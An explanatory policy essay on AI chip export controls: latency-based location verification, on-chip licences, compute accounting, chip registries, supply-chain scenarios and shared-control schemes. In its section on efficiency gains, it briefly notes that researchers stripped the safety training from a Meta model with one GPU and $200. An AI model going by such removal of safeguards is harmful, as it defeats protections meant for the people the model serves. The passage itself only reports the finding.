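Once a chip has left the United States, BIS, the American export-control agency, has no reliable way to know where it ends up, according to an expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A location check would narrow this down by timing a message. A server at a known place contacts the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server in kilometres is at most

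$$d = 150\,t .$$

If a chip that Nvidia sold to a company in Singapore answers a server there in 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive early. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, concludes that this method is harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

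The check's weak point is the chip's secret key, because someone who extracted the key could put it in a computer in Singapore and send the chip to Shenzhen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that existing chips probably could not protect their keys from a determined government, and that secure new ones were at least two years away. Most smugglers have fewer resources than a government, so a less secure check could still catch some of them.

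The chip's designer would have to do much of the work. For Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would write the software and give it access to the key, while the data centre would install the software and keep the chips connected. IAPS judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends that an independent, BIS-certified company run the servers, and that one body track where each chip should be, even after a resale. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so inspectors would have to follow up suspicious cases in person. That could be difficult for BIS, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as extremely short of resources. CSET expects location checks to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but believes their shortcomings have received too little attention.

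The US Congress may soon require some kind of check on exported advanced chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported in July that the Chip Security Act was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would require a security mechanism on these chips within a year of becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead of location checks. If the audits were predictable, a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

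The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass. Still, IAPS and CSET both found location checks feasible, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods that could be ready in about a year.

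### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Some proposals would build restrictions into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe a small extra processor on the chip that holds a digital licence. A regulator would renew the licence from time to time, and if it expired the chip would slow down or stop. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group, which is enough to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run.

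The chip designer would have to include an on-chip licence before TSMC made the chips. Technicians could instead attach a separate secure processor, in a tamper-proof case, to chips already in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and fit. New chips replace old ones quickly when sales are growing. If sales doubled every year, chips sold after a rule took effect would make up half of all chips after one year and three-quarters after two.

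Inspectors could also check a data centre's records. In "compute accounting", the operator lists every job the chips have done, the inspectors re-run a sample, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. If such a run takes $K$ chip-hours and a country's $N$ chips work for $H$ hours, inspectors must account for at least a share

$$v = 1 - \frac{K}{N H}$$

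of the total. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations, $K$ is 94 million. Over a year, inspectors would have to account for just under half of the work of 20,000 H100s, 89 per cent for 100,000 and 99 per cent for a million. Distributed training makes this harder, because a government could combine unexplained hours from many sites. Even if each site passed by itself, the country as a whole might not.

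### Three possible futures

How much a government can do with these tools depends on who ends up making the chips.

| Measure | Other countries gain only data centres | The US and its allies duplicate fabs | China completes a separate chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Works for new chips | Works, with more plants to watch | Needs China to open its fabs |
| Location checks | Exporter can make them a condition of sale | Work if the allies adopt the same rule | Cover only Western chips |
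| Reporting by data centres | Needs the host's consent | Needs the host's consent | Needs China's consent too |
| Limits on new supply | Strong | Need wider agreement, except on machines | Fail against China and its customers |
| Verified agreement | Few suppliers, many hosts | More suppliers, many hosts | Needs the most trust |

If countries build their own data centres but not their own chips, the United States and its chip-making allies keep control of new supply. The Gulf states and most of Europe are already close to this situation. A chip registry could then begin at the factory, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the newest AI chips. The registry would record each chip's owner and location, and the owner would have to report every sale. Registering chips already in use would be much harder, since there are millions of them and nobody has tracked them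 centrally.

As chips are installed in more countries, more governments gain authority over them. An American regulator can't enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or order it to report its customers unless the UAE agrees or has accepted this as a condition of sale. Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement is easier to reach when fewer countries have enough chips to break it, so each country that builds a large enough data centre programme adds a government that has to join. Suppliers would still have some influence over a host country that broke the agreement, because without new supplies its chips would soon fall behind.

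A future with duplicate fabs is further off, although TSMC's Arizona plants and Japan's Rapidus are steps towards it. Today, several allies can each stop production alone. If three countries each had a complete chain, all three would have to agree on any limit. Suppose each independently had a 50 per cent chance of supporting a halt. The chance that production stopped would be $1 - 0.5^3$, or about 88 per cent, if each held an essential stage, but only $0.5^3$, or 12.5 per cent, if each had its own chain. Duplication therefore protects customers from a sudden decision by one government, but it also makes it harder to slow AI down when most governments want to.

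All three chains would still need EUV machines from ASML, so the Netherlands could limit expansion over several years. The allies would be worse off if this future arrived only in part, with the United States able to make and package accelerators at home while they still lacked a stage of production. The United States would then need Taiwan less and could restrict exports with less fear of retaliation.

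China could build a separate chip supply chain, though given the state of its lithography, this would probably happen in the 2030s. Washington could then no longer limit China's supply, and a country that disliked American conditions could buy Chinese chips instead, if China had any to spare. Governments that wanted common limits would need China's agreement and a way to check that everyone was complying.

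*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to check compliance, so that the system still works if one fails. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but neither side would trust chips from the other's factories, which could contain backdoors. The two sides could instead attach devices that both had inspected, either to intercept data passing between chips or to measure things like power use. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

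Baker and colleagues think the whistleblower programmes and interviews are nearly ready, but expect cheats to get round the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. The US Senate has already passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A whistleblower who exposed a secret Chinese data centre would take a far greater risk than someone who reported smuggling.

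Hidden data centres are the hardest problem in this future. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites and power records would reliably find one, except perhaps a site with more than 50,000 AI chips. They would track chips from the factory instead, which would mean foreign inspectors inside Chinese fabs and Chinese inspectors in Arizona or Taiwan. Nuclear treaties provide a precedent for continuous monitoring by a rival, but the governments that signed them had decided that an unchecked arms race was worse than being monitored.

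### Efficiency gains and building around controls

Better training methods weaken hardware limits. At the rate given earlier, they cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about 23 in three years. A model that needed 13,000 H100s for 300 days would then need fewer than 600. An overseas data centre may now rent roughly 760 to Chinese customers without an American licence.

Sastry and colleagues reply that better methods also help the richest developers, who have more compute than anyone else and will use both to build still more capable models. Regulating the largest clusters would therefore still cover the most advanced models. That would help with dangers that appear first at the frontier and give society some time to prepare before others catch up. It wouldn't help with small specialised models. The protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 used less than a thousandth of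 the compute in the American reporting threshold. Researchers have also removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single GPU and $200.

Another objection is that countries will replace any hardware that others can use against them. China is already doing so, and the H200 sales have not changed its course, as Tang and Tran conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Restraint might work better with countries that have not yet decided to build their own chips. A registry or a location check gives them much less reason to do so than a remote off switch does. Even so, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign buyers would keep trusting American technology with embedded controls.

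### Who gets to use the lever

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could also use hardware controls to spy on people, protect powerful companies or entrench authoritarian rule. Hosting protects a country mainly because its machines keep working after a foreign cut-off, and an on-chip licence would remove that protection. If the licence expired every month, a foreign government could shut down a hospital's servers as easily as it withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026.

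Location checks are much less dangerous because they need not affect whether a chip works. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But a foreign customer may not trust an American company to keep its data from the American government, and a later law could change the arrangement. The independent operator that CSET recommends would be more reassuring if it were not subject to only one government.

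Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that private control over infrastructure most threatens people's rights when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review. These criteria also apply to governments. The June order was opaque and foreign users had no obvious way to appeal, but they could switch to other models. A country whose accelerators stopped working would have no such substitute. A government could make hardware controls more legitimate by giving reasons and allowing appeals, even if supply stayed concentrated.

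### Sharing control

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This could work through digital signatures, with a chip carrying out an instruction only when enough members have signed it. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one person to open. If all five members of a group had to approve a shutdown, any one of them could block it to protect a country that was breaking the rules. If three approvals were enough, no member could order or block a shutdown alone, though a dependent country could still be outvoted.

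Several governments could also buy most new AI chips together and release them gradually. In Sastry and colleagues' example, such a "compute reserve" might review the risks every six months and, if AI was advancing too fast, hold back half of the chips that buyers had ordered. Members would have a say over supply that they now lack, but the reserve would be expensive and its chips would lose value in storage. Governments could instead build a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and send the resulting models to approved organisations in each member country. The weights would then be on local machines, so access couldn't be suddenly withdrawn, but each copy would be one more that thieves could steal.

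These schemes all require the United States to give up some power, and it has recently shown little sign of wanting to. But dependent countries can offer access, because remote checks can't replace inspectors on the ground, who need the host's permission. A host could accept inspections and report its largest customers in return for a binding promise of chips, spare parts and software updates. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and may share in civilian nuclear technology. A host's offer is strongest while American chips are the only good ones and Washington still worries about where they go. If China begins exporting competitive accelerators, hosts will have another supplier, but an American promise of supply will also give Washington less influence over how they use AI.
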